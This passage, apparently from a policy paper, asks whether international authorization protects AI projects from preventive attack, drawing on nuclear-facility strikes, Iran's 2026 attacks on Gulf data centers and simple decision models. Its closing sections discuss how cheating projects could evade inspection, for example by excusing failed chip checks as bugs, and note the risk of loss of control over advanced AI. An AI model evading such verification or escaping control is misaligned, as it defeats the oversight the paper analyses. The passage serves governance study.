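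Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called the 2015 Iran nuclear deal a historic mistake. Israel's military chief of staff, Gadi Eisenkot, was more positive. In January 2016 he called it a turning point that brought both risks and opportunities, and said it had reduced the immediate threat by rolling back Iran's nuclear capability and improving outside monitoring. Realists would expect this focus on capability and monitoring. The UN Security Council's endorsement mattered to the extent that it helped secure those changes.

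No state is known to have attacked Iran's enrichment plants between January 2016, when the 2015 nuclear deal was implemented, and May 2018, when the United States withdrew. It is unclear which part of the arrangement protected them, because UN approval, intrusive inspections, low nuclear capability and American participation were all in place at the same time.

The next few years separate these factors somewhat. After the United States left the agreement, Iran stayed within the limits on its nuclear capability for about a year and then began to exceed them. The Council's endorsement, Resolution 2231, remained in force and inspectors continued to visit, but this did not prevent sabotage. In July 2020, an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, and in April 2021 another blast cut power to the enrichment halls. Iran blamed Israel, which did not formally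 claim responsibility.

The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, when the Council was demanding that Iran stop enriching. Saboteurs therefore used covert methods both before and after the Council approved enrichment. Institutionalists might argue that approval pushed Israel toward secret methods, since Israel didn't openly bomb Natanz during those years, but the earlier sabotage makes this less likely.

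By June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. On June 12, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, hitting Natanz and the uranium conversion complex at Isfahan. On June 22, the United States bombed both sites and Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain.

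Military changes explain the timing better than the vote does. In the autumn of 2024, Israel crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran relied on to retaliate, and destroyed much of Iran's air defense. These changes lowered *c* in the rule and raised *s*, the chance that an attack works. Netanyahu said that he had ordered preparations for the attack in November 2024, seven months before the board's finding.

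Britain, France and Germany then used a procedure in Resolution 2231 to bring back the old UN sanctions, which returned in late September 2025 over Russian and Chinese objections. In November, the IAEA board urged Iran to account for its enriched uranium. Davenport (2025) reported in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran responded by canceling an agreement on resuming safeguards at the bombed sites.

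The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, saying they were targeting its leadership and military infrastructure, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026). The war did not resolve the dispute over Iran's nuclear program. On June 10, the IAEA board noted in its resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium for about a year. Hostilities resumed in July, a ceasefire was in place by August, and the board reported Iran to the Security Council in September, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

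| Case | Legal status | Inspection | Weapons-relevant capability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Declared reactor in an NPT state | IAEA safeguards | Potential source of plutonium, not yet running | Israel destroyed it |
| Bushehr, 1984–88 | Declared power plant in an NPT state | Little nuclear material to inspect | Low | Iraq bombed it repeatedly |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | Undeclared, in breach | None | Plutonium reactor close to operation | Israel destroyed it |
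| Natanz and Fordow, 2016–18 | Endorsed by Resolution 2231 | Intrusive | Low, within agreed limits | No known attack |
| Natanz, 2020–21 | Resolution 2231 in force, but the US had left the deal and Iran was exceeding its limits | Frequent, reduced from February 2021 | Growing | Saboteurs damaged it twice |
| Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, June 2025 | Declared, in a state newly found in breach | Routine safeguards only | Material for about ten bombs, if enriched further | Israel bombed two of the sites, the US all three |
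| Bushehr, June 2025 | Declared, in the same state | Routine safeguards | Low | Left alone |
| Bushehr, 2026 | Declared, with UN sanctions on Iran restored | Some visits after June 2025 | Low | Projectiles landed at or near it, with no confirmed direct attack |

Capability predicts the outcomes in the table better than legal status does. The exception is Bushehr in the 1980s, which Iraq bombed as part of a wider campaign against Iran's economy. But the table includes only programs that some state feared. Japan, Brazil and the Netherlands enrich uranium under safeguards without anyone threatening to bomb them. Safeguards may be part of the reason, but the selection problem applies here too, because these countries' relations with other states might have kept them safe anyway.

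### Why attackers left Bushehr alone

In June 2025, Iran's Bushehr power plant and its enrichment sites were all under safeguards, and the IAEA board had just found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The sites had the same status under the NPT, so that status can't explain why attackers bombed the enrichment sites but not Bushehr.

Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, restricts attacks on nuclear power stations if they might release radiation and harm civilians, but it doesn't cover enrichment plants. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it, and Israel hasn't signed. A plant also loses protection if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to stop that support. An attacker has considerable room to interpret these conditions.

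The legal difference between Iran's enrichment and its Bushehr power reactor grew in September 2025, when the old UN resolutions were restored. As the IAEA board recalled, they require Iran to suspend enrichment, reprocessing and work on heavy water. They don't require it to stop running an ordinary power reactor such as Bushehr. States that recognize the restored resolutions have since regarded Iran's enrichment as unlawful, but not Bushehr's operation. However, Israel and the United States had already spared Bushehr in June, so the restored resolutions can't have been the reason.

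The plant's low value for making weapons is a simpler explanation for the choice. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel, Russia is supposed to take the spent fuel back, and Iran has no known plant for extracting plutonium from it. Destroying the plant would have done little to delay a bomb, so under the rule even a perfectly executed attack would barely lower *p*.

The risk of spreading radiation gives attackers a reason to avoid hitting a running reactor. Iran's Bushehr reactor holds a large amount of radioactive material and stands on the coast of the Persian Gulf, whose Arab states drink desalinated seawater. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned the Security Council in June 2025 that a direct hit could cause a very large release of radioactivity. Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin gave a similar reason for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor before it started running, saying that a later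 attack would have spread radiation over Baghdad. Iraq's raids on Bushehr also came before the plant operated.

Fear of radiation doesn't always keep soldiers away from nuclear plants. In 2022, Russian forces fired on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant and seized it, the first time an invader had taken over an operating nuclear power plant (South Asian Voices, 2026). But Russia wanted to hold the plant rather than destroy it. The South Asian Voices commentary treats that attack and the recent strikes in Iran as signs that the norm against attacking nuclear sites is eroding.

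Bushehr also had Russian workers, and President Vladimir Putin said in June 2025 that Israel had promised to keep them safe. The 2026 war imperfectly tested whether their presence protected the plant, because Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, evacuated hundreds of its staff. A Russian manager at the site said that only 20 had stayed and that the infrastructure was undamaged (Захарова, 2026, *Сотрудник АЭС "Бушер" объяснил, почему персонал из РФ быстро вернулся к работе*).

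If the workers had been the plant's main protection, their departure should have made it more vulnerable to attack. Projectiles landed at or near the site in March and April. But on July 10, Grossi said the IAEA had not observed or confirmed any direct attack on the plant, according to Xinhua's *IAEA chief says any attacks on nuclear power plants unacceptable* (2026). Today.Az's *IAEA* (2026) reported that he knew only of attacks near it.

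Twenty Russians may still have been enough to make an attacker cautious, and Moscow also had an interest in the two additional reactors Rosatom was building at Bushehr. By November Rosatom planned to raise its staff there to 300, according to Press TV's *Rosatom to increase personnel at Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant to 300* (2026). Earlier attackers had shown less concern for foreigners. Israel's raid on Osirak killed a French civilian, and an Iraqi raid on Bushehr in 1987 killed a West German nuclear official. But Russia could do much more harm to Israel or the United States than France was likely to do to Israel, or West Germany to Iraq.

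The best explanation for why nobody set out to destroy Bushehr is that it had little value for making weapons. Attackers probably took care around it because of the radiation risk, and Russian involvement may have made them more careful. Legal standing seems to have contributed least to its protection. An AI data center would have no radiation risk to deter attackers, and a leading project would certainly have strategic value. A project could more easily copy the Russian involvement, for instance by employing engineers from a powerful third country that the rival doesn't want to antagonize.

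### What predicts an attack

Individual cases can mislead, so Fuhrmann and Kreps tested the causes of such attacks statistically in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). They compiled the instances between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear infrastructure of a state without nuclear weapons. It is useful to include attacks that were considered but not carried out, because a list of bombings alone would omit the cases in which something restrained the attacker.

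They found that states are more likely to target a nuclear program under three conditions:

- the two states have a history of violent conflict
- the state with the program is highly autocratic
- the two states' foreign policy interests diverge

Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated a coefficient of 2.845 for violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006. Fox and colleagues got the same figure in 2020 when they reran the analysis with the original data and code, according to a record of reproductions of the study. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is fairly certain to be positive, but its size is uncertain.

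Neither the risk of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation appeared to deter attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept serious consequences if they think another country's bomb would be a major threat to them. This is the most direct statistical support for the realist position.

Treaty membership isn't one of the three predictors, but it may still have had an effect. The NPT came into force only in 1970, so no state could be a member for about half of the period. A modest effect is also hard to detect because attacks are rare. Fuhrmann counts little more than a dozen cases since 1941 in which a state targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons.

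An analysis that combines considered and actual strikes will miss cases in which fear of condemnation helped stop a government that had already started planning. India's plans against Kahuta, for example, count as serious consideration of a strike, even though India held back partly because it feared condemnation. Condemnation may therefore do little to stop leaders from wanting to attack but still occasionally stop them from giving the final order. That would help an AI project, though its owners could hardly rely on it.

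### Whether a finding of breach makes attack easier to justify

If approval makes an attack harder to justify, an official finding that the approved party broke the rules might make justifying one easier. Israel attacked Iran one day after the IAEA board voted for such a finding, which seems to support this, but the finding was fairly narrow.

The IAEA's board found that Iran's many failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance, according to the German broadcaster DW. Nineteen members voted in favor, three voted against and eleven abstained. The evidence came from the agency's May 31 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency reported that Iran had failed to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities at three locations, which it linked to a secret program that lasted until the early 2000s. Days after Israel attacked Iran,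 Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said it had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

The IAEA board's finding that Iran had breached its obligations gave nobody a legal right to use force. Under the agency's statute, the board reports a breach to the UN, and only the Security Council could then authorize an attack, which it never did. Still, a government can use an official finding of a breach to persuade people who won't read the details. Iran accused the agency of supplying a pretext for the war.

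Governments reacted more mildly to the June 2025 strikes on Iran than to the 1981 raid on Osirak. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid but adopted no resolution condemning the strikes. The G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself and said that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon. Many other states, including Russia, China and most Arab governments, condemned Israel's attack.

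The breach was one of several differences between the two cases. The United States, which voted to condemn Israel in 1981, joined the bombing in 2025 and could veto any resolution. Iran also had a stockpile of highly enriched uranium, while Osirak had never run. Governments objected even less after the al-Kibar raid, though the board didn't formally find Syria in breach until 2011. Evidence of a secret reactor probably mattered more to them than any formal decision.

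Earlier findings also show that censure doesn't always lead to an attack. Before 2025, the IAEA board had found six states in breach: Iraq in 1991, Romania in 1992, North Korea in 1993, Libya in 2004, Iran in 2005 and Syria in 2011. Only Iraq had a nuclear site hit by air strikes soon afterward, when the United States struck an enrichment plant in 1993 to punish it for obstructing UN inspectors. The United States considered bombing North Korea in 1994 but negotiated instead. Almost twenty years passed between the first finding against Iran and the first open bombing of its enrichment plants. Two months after the board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, Rosatom was adding staff at Bushehr, so it probably didn't expect the referral to lead to another war.

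A finding seems most likely to matter, then, when a state already wants to attack and is worried about the reaction. The rule shows how it could leave a project worse off than if it had never sought approval. Suppose attacking an unapproved project costs the rival 10, attacking an approved one costs 12, and attacking one that the authorizing body has found in breach costs only 9, because the attacker can cite the breach. A rival with a *p* of 0.26 and the other base values has a left side of

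$$0.5\,[\,0.26\times100-0.74\times10\,]=9.3.$$

It would attack the project in breach but not the unapproved or approved projects. The finding would probably also raise *p* and so strengthen the motive further.

An AI authorizing body could not avoid this danger by refusing to find breaches, because rivals would learn little from an approval that it never withdraws. But findings can also damage inspection, as they did in Iran. Iran answered the June 2025 resolution by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at Fordow, and the November resolution by canceling its agreement with the IAEA. An authorizing body might do better to set a deadline for correcting the problem when it finds a breach, and to ask states not to use force in the meantime. The IAEA board did something similar in June 2026, when it criticized Iran and supported a diplomatic solution. Fighting resumed in July,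 which shows that such a request can do little to restrain states already at war.

In the early 1980s, during negotiations on radiological weapons, Japan proposed tying protection to legal standing by banning attacks on nuclear facilities as long as they were under IAEA safeguards. This would have reassured states that didn't want to protect secret weapons programs, but negotiators never agreed on a ban. Later conventions on nuclear terrorism and the protection of nuclear material exclude the activities of armed forces during a conflict, so they mostly address sabotage by others.

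### How a nuclear-armed AI developer differs

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other states bombed their nuclear facilities. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have them. Fuhrmann and Kreps studied only attacks on states without nuclear weapons, so their finding that retaliation doesn't deter attackers may not apply to an American or Chinese AI project.

Governments have considered such attacks even against countries that had nuclear weapons. Some American officials called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered bombing Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969. Neither attack took place. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, although Israel was already believed to have nuclear weapons. The missiles missed, and Israel did not retaliate.

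Against an opponent like this, condemnation matters very little to a rival compared with nuclear retaliation. Suppose the threat of retaliation raises *c* from 10 to 100, while the rival fears for its survival and sets *L* at 1,000. With the other base values, it attacks if *p* is above about 0.208. If approval adds 2 to *c*, the threshold rises only to about 0.212, so approval would change very few rivals' decisions.

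A government is unlikely to start a nuclear war over covert sabotage such as a damaged power supply, particularly if it isn't sure who was responsible. The explosions at Natanz are therefore a better guide to the danger facing an American or Chinese project than the bombing of Osirak. They are also among the least encouraging cases for the idea that authorization protects a project, since Resolution 2231 was in force at the time.

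According to Fuhrmann, every strike on the nuclear program of a state without nuclear weapons had a non-democratic target. If this pattern held for AI, a Chinese project would be in more danger from the United States than an American project would be from China. But the United States and Israel carried out many of those strikes, so the pattern may be better evidence of whom they fear than of how China would choose a target.

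AI projects also differ from nuclear programs in their vulnerability to physical attack. Israel needed to destroy only one main facility in Iraq and one in Syria. An attack on a large AI data center could delay the next training run by depriving the project of computing power. But it could not eliminate a finished system as the Osirak raid eliminated a reactor, because a company can store copies of a trained model elsewhere, and it wouldn't erase what the researchers had learned.

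An AI project in a country without nuclear weapons would be more like Osirak, especially if a foreign company supplied the equipment. The data centers that Iran has threatened in the Persian Gulf are sites of this sort. Moderately worse consequences for the attacker could still influence the decision to attack such a site, if the attacker isn't already fighting the host country or its allies.

India and Pakistan have the most encouraging legal arrangement between nuclear-armed rivals. In 1988, soon after India made plans to attack Kahuta, they signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of those sites every year. Neither is known to have attacked a listed site since, even during their fighting in May 2025. Fear of nuclear retaliation may well be the main reason. The two countries also made this promise themselves, and a rival of an approved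 AI project may not have made one.

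## What threats against AI data centers have responded to so far

Since March 2026, Iran has attacked commercial data centers in the Persian Gulf and threatened the large AI campus that American and Emirati companies are building near Abu Dhabi.

### Iran's attacks and threats in 2026

The first attack came on March 1, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The targets were data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to banks, governments and other companies. Chan's *Iran's revenge* (2026) reports AWS's account that drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and that another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of deliberate military targeting of commercial data centers. *Iranian Data Strikes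 Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense institute RUSI, considers it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the Emirati sites, because Iran's other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise.

More attacks and threats followed, and Iran usually gave a reason or a condition.

| Date (2026) | Attack or threat | Reason or condition that Iran gave |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Drones damaged three AWS sites | The Bahrain site's supposed support for enemy military and intelligence work |
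| Early April | Strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain | Retaliation for assassinations |
| April 3 | Video threatening Stargate UAE | If the US bombed Iranian power and desalination plants |
| July 21 | Claimed missile strike on Amazon's main Bahrain hub | Retaliation for a US attack on an unfinished nuclear plant |
| October 11 | Threat to cables, data centers and AI facilities | If intense fighting resumed |
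| November 30 | Threat to US companies' AI data centers | If the US struck Iran again |

Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire after the April strike, according to UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*. The July claim is less certain. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) said its cruise missiles had "destroyed" the hub, but Amazon, Bahrain and the United States had not responded when Kamiar (2026) reported the claim in *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*.

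OpenAI is one of the companies behind Stargate UAE, the $30 billion first phase of a campus near Abu Dhabi. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) reports that an IRGC general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, published a video that showed the site in satellite images and boasted that nothing stayed hidden from Iran. The location had not been public, so if secrecy was meant to protect the project, it failed before the first phase was finished. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

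The autumn threats came from Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026) ran the Associated Press account of the October threat. The Egyptian outlet Veto (2026) quoted Rezaei as saying that valuable American assets in the Emirates and the Strait of Hormuz were not yet on Iran's target list. That claim is odd because the Stargate video had come out six months earlier.

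In November he told CNN that "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet" (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He also said that "this time" Iran would target AI data centers. *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) likewise describes the sites that Iran had already hit as non-AI facilities. So far, Iran has threatened a major AI site but has damaged only ordinary cloud computing.

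### The permissions the sites had

The Gulf projects had ample government approval, and the Emirati project had especially strong support from its host state. The American and Emirati governments jointly announced the campus in May 2025, according to the Chinese newspaper Global Times (2026). The Emirati AI company G42 leads it, and the country's national security adviser, a brother of the president, controls G42.

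The United States also approved. According to The Straits Times, the Emirates got access to advanced American chips in return for cutting AI ties with China and investing in Stargate's data centers in America. Exporters need a US license to send the most advanced AI chips to the Emirates. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized the sale to G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. Those requirements gave information about the chips to Washington but not to Iran.

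None of this was authorization by an international body. The nearest thing to international protection was a Security Council vote on March 11. Members demanded, by 13 votes to none, that Iran stop attacking its Gulf neighbors, according to NDTV's *The Dangerous List of Tech Firms Iran Plans to Target*. Neither Russia nor China used its veto. Iran struck Amazon's Bahrain site again about three weeks later, so the demand didn't protect that site, though it may have prevented some other attacks.

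During a war, a building's permits have little bearing on whether an enemy may lawfully attack it. Under the law of armed conflict, a civilian site becomes a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on Amazon Data Centers* notes that these rules apply equally to the aggressor and the victim.

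Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to identify the role of such centers in the enemy's military and intelligence work. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) notes that the American military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence functions, but nobody outside has established whether the strikes affected any of it. There is reason to doubt that they did. An article from Georgia Tech cites the Just Security researchers, who say that American rules require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on American bases unless they have special authorization. The researchers did not know of any authorization to move it to the Gulf. Such an authorization could have made the sites easier to attack lawfully by allowing them to hold military data.

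An international body that approved an AI project could require it to do no military work, which would weaken the justification for attacking it as a military target. But an attacker can still accuse the project of military work. Channels linked to the IRGC named 18 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and G42, as "legitimate targets" for supposedly enabling American and Israeli operations with their technology (The Express Tribune, 2026).

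Rezaei seems to have little faith in legal protection. According to Iran International (2026), he argued in August that the American attacks on Iran showed that NPT membership offers little protection. Iran still appeals to international law when it is attacked. On the day the IRGC claimed to have destroyed Amazon's hub, Iranian diplomats in Vienna asked the IAEA and the Security Council to condemn the American attack on the nuclear plant.

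### Leverage rather than prevention

Iran's stated reasons for its threats were assassinations, bombing and military support, not what a powerful AI system might do. Iranian officials did not say that Stargate UAE was close to superintelligence or lacked a proper license. The United States could meet Rezaei's condition by not attacking Iran, without shutting down any chips in Abu Dhabi. By contrast, a project's owners can end the kind of preventive threat MAIM describes only by changing or stopping the project.

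Outside analysts mostly interpret the threats as attempts to gain leverage. Stephen (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*, thinks Rezaei wanted to make renewed military action more damaging to Washington, economically and politically. Andreas Krieg of King's College London, quoted in Global Times, thinks Rezaei was also addressing Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha, so that they would press the United States not to attack. Data centers are only one kind of target in this campaign. ACLED, which collects data on armed conflict, found in *Gulf's critical infrastructure presents lasting vulnerability* (2026) that Iran and the groups it backs hit energy facilities most often, followed by airports and ports.

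A small calculation shows why authorization would have little effect on a threat like this. Suppose renewed American strikes would cost Iran 100, and Iran puts the chance of them at 50%. If threatening the data centers lowers that chance to 45%, the threat is worth

$$(0.50-0.45)\times100=5$$

to Iran. The chance that the project itself harms Iran, *p*, does not appear anywhere. In the rule for the rival's choice, a rival with a *p* of zero and the other base values would have a left side of −5 and would leave the project alone even if attacking cost nothing. Iran could believe that the data centers were harmless and still have a good reason to threaten them.

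War also weakens the penalty that approval is supposed to create. Iran was already under bombardment and sanctions. Stephen notes that attacks on civilian technology would damage Iran's relations with its neighbors and could widen the conflict, but Iran had already fired at those neighbors' airports, so it had less to lose.

Approval could even make threats against a site more effective. If it reassured investors and they doubled their investment in the campus, an attack would do more economic damage. The investors' nationality would matter too. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* argues that the Gulf states invited attack by choosing American AI partners over Chinese ones. If Chinese companies had owned part of the campus, Iran would have risked angering a country that buys much of its oil, just as attackers at Bushehr risked angering Russia.

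Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks the attacks were not only about the war. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026), he argues that Iran designed the March strikes to create hesitation about the Emirates' AI plans, but that this failed. That aim would be closer to prevention, since slower investment means less computing power. But it would work by frightening investors, who do not seem very frightened. In September, Microsoft promised to spend more than $10 billion on AI infrastructure in the Middle East by 2030.

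The United States and Israel also hit a computing center. An airstrike on April 6 destroyed servers and decades of research data at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, according to an open letter from the university's president (2026). *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that the center supported Iran's AI platform. Israel said it was attacking military infrastructure at Iranian academic institutions. Iranian academics and students quoted in *How Iran's universities became a target* (Hearst, 2026) said the aim was to end the country's technological autonomy.

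If they are right, this strike was closer to a preventive attack than anything Iran did in the Gulf. But about 30 universities were attacked, so the attackers may not have been especially interested in Sharif's AI. Both sides justified striking computing centers by alleging that the centers were used by the military, and neither complained that the other's AI lacked approval.

The Gulf attacks are therefore a weak test of whether legality protects an AI project. They are decent evidence that approval by a host state and an ally doesn't stop an enemy in wartime, but much weaker evidence about a rival at peace that fears the project itself. Such a rival might hesitate to attack a project the Security Council had approved.

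### How the Emirates responded

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. On September 11, Reuters reported that they were likely to replace most of the planned 26-square-kilometer, 5-gigawatt campus with a network of data centers spread across the country. The account in The Straits Times relies on six unnamed people, including an American official and a Western diplomat. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to being final, and G42 said work was progressing as planned.

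The 1-gigawatt first phase is expected to stay where it is, with some added protection. For the rest, the officials are considering drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. They may also put some buildings underground and the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. All the changes Reuters describes are physical. In the rule, they lower *s*, the chance that an attack works, whatever the attacker's motive.

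Dispersal reduces the damage from each hit, but it evidently has limits when the attacker can reach several sites at once. If the other 4 gigawatts were split equally among eight sites, shutting down one would remove 10% of the planned total. Amazon already spreads its work among several data centers. Mike Chapple, an IT professor whom Chan quotes, says that losing one should make little difference, but losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity. In September, six months after the first strikes, AWS's services in the region were still disrupted.

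Burying and scattering computers also has drawbacks for AI. Training a large model is harder when its chips are far apart, because they constantly exchange data. Each site also needs its own defenses. Outsiders would find the computers harder to observe, too. That matters little to Iran, which cares about the sites as American assets, but a rival that feared what the Emirates were training might become more suspicious.

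### American and Chinese statements

Iran has openly threatened to attack data centers, but Washington and Beijing do not appear to have made such threats against each other. American officials' statements and actions on the Gulf campus give some idea of their concerns. When the United States and the Emirates announced the campus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a milestone toward President Trump's vision of American dominance in AI, a remark that Global Times repeated for Chinese readers in December 2026. Both this remark and the condition that the Emirates cut AI ties with China concern who has the most capable AI, and neither involves legal standing.

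Lutnick's remark would also be awkward for anyone seeking international approval of such a project, because Chinese officials can cite an American cabinet member as saying that the project serves American dominance.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the two governments' best-known joint position on AI. It concerns how states use AI and sets no conditions on who may build it.

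Commentators raised a similar danger in September 2026, around the time of Xi's state visit to Washington. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) retells a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship. In *US v China* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, Cory Alpert warns that AI systems could take hostile actions without any political decision, and calls for guard rails.

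These are commentators' arguments, and the two governments may not share them. The danger they describe also differs from the one authorization is meant to address. The analyst's model did not need to be secret, unlicensed or close to superintelligence to bring two nuclear powers closer to a clash. Even if an international body had approved the model's training, the same mistake could still have happened, unless the approval also covered how the military used the model.

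## Whether authorization matters without inspection

No permit for the Gulf data centers gave Iran a way to check what was inside. People disagree about how much authorization could achieve without such a check. One position is that only inspection matters, because a rival that can see what a project is doing doesn't need an international body's opinion of it, and otherwise has no reason to trust that opinion. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to this when they call a treaty without verification toothless. Institutionalists such as Thompson and Voeten give reasons to think that authorization has some effect without inspection, since neither political cover nor condemnation requires anyone to enter the building. A position between these is that authorization and inspection need each other. The authorization sets limits and gives inspectors a legal right to enter, and their findings give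 the rival a reason to believe the authorization.

### How likely inspectors must be to catch a cheat

In the cheap-talk model, a benign project and a dominance-seeking one both gained 20 if the rival tolerated them and paid 2 for approval, so both applied and the rival learned nothing. Inspection can separate them. Suppose inspectors catch a dominance-seeking project with probability *d*, and a project they catch loses 40. Such a project now expects to pay 2 + 40*d* for a gain of 20, so it stays away if

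$$2+40d>20,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad d>0.45.$$

The benign project has nothing for inspectors to find and still comes out 18 ahead.

If *d* is 0.8, the dominance-seeking project expects to pay 34 and doesn't apply. The rival can then treat every approved project as benign and lower *p*, its estimate of the chance of grave harm, from 0.3 to zero. If *d* is 0.4, the expected payment is 18, slightly less than the gain. Both kinds of project apply, *p* stays at 0.3, and in the base case the rival attacks.

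Inspectors who are too weak to keep dominance-seeking projects away can still reassure a rival that waits for their findings. With a *d* of 0.4 they miss 60% of such projects, so the chance that a project with a clean record is one of them is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.6}{0.3\times0.6+0.7}\approx0.20.$$

The left side of the rival's decision rule then falls to about 6, so the rival holds back. But a rival that expects the project to become unstoppable within months may not wait that long.

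Several mediocre inspections can replace a good one. If each visit independently has a 20% chance of catching the project, three visits catch it about 49% of the time, just above the threshold. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to random checks on computers, which have to catch a cheat only once. The post also points out that cheaters have an obvious excuse, because a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a faulty chip or a bug in the checking software. If inspectors accept that excuse every time, *d* falls toward zero. If they never accept it, honest projects risk the penalty too. In this example, a benign project with more than a 45% risk of a false accusation would not apply either.

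The threshold also rises with the value of toleration. If toleration is worth 60 to a dominance-seeking project, the project loses only 42 even when detection is certain, so it applies for authorization anyway. With a *d* of 0.8, the penalty would have to exceed 72.5 to deter it, and somebody would have to be strong enough to impose that penalty.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that an agreement not to build superintelligence can hold even if verification is far from perfect, because each side would break it only if it expected the other to do so. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state it leaves behind gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other is holding back too.

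That result depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for the state left behind. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, so being left behind should be much worse than racing. If its payoff is −100, a state needs to be about 93% confident in the other's restraint. They could reply that a race should also have a very low payoff because it might end in war or loss of control. If a mutual race is worth −90, the required confidence falls to about 56%. The quality of inspection needed therefore depends largely on how much worse it is to be left behind than to race.

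### What inspectors would have to establish

Inspectors would have to find out what the project is training, who controls it and whether anybody can control it at all.

It is hard to settle once and for all what a project is training. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of MAIM from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says one difficulty is that even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a given task, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Further training and added software tools can also extend a finished model's abilities, so an inspector's judgment in March could be out of date by June. Testing a model's behavior may not be enough either. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), governments may also want to know a model's training history and innate properties.

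To establish who controls the project, inspectors would need to know who can instruct the system, who can copy it and who can shut it down. Those people could change while the hardware stayed the same. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, making a coup much more likely to succeed. A rival might trust the current government's plans and still fear whoever takes over the project next.

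Whether anybody can control the system is the hardest of these to establish. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful behavior before it happens. Researchers are trying to understand models' internal workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another MIRI report, inspectors should not rely on current behavioral tests, partly because these tests can't assess what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do.

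Legal approval is at best evidence about the owners' intentions. An international body can forbid applicants to seek dominance, but forbidding accidents wouldn't prevent them. Hendrycks and colleagues think a full-speed intelligence recursion would lead to loss of control by default, even with the best existing safeguards. The owners' good intentions would do little to reduce that risk.

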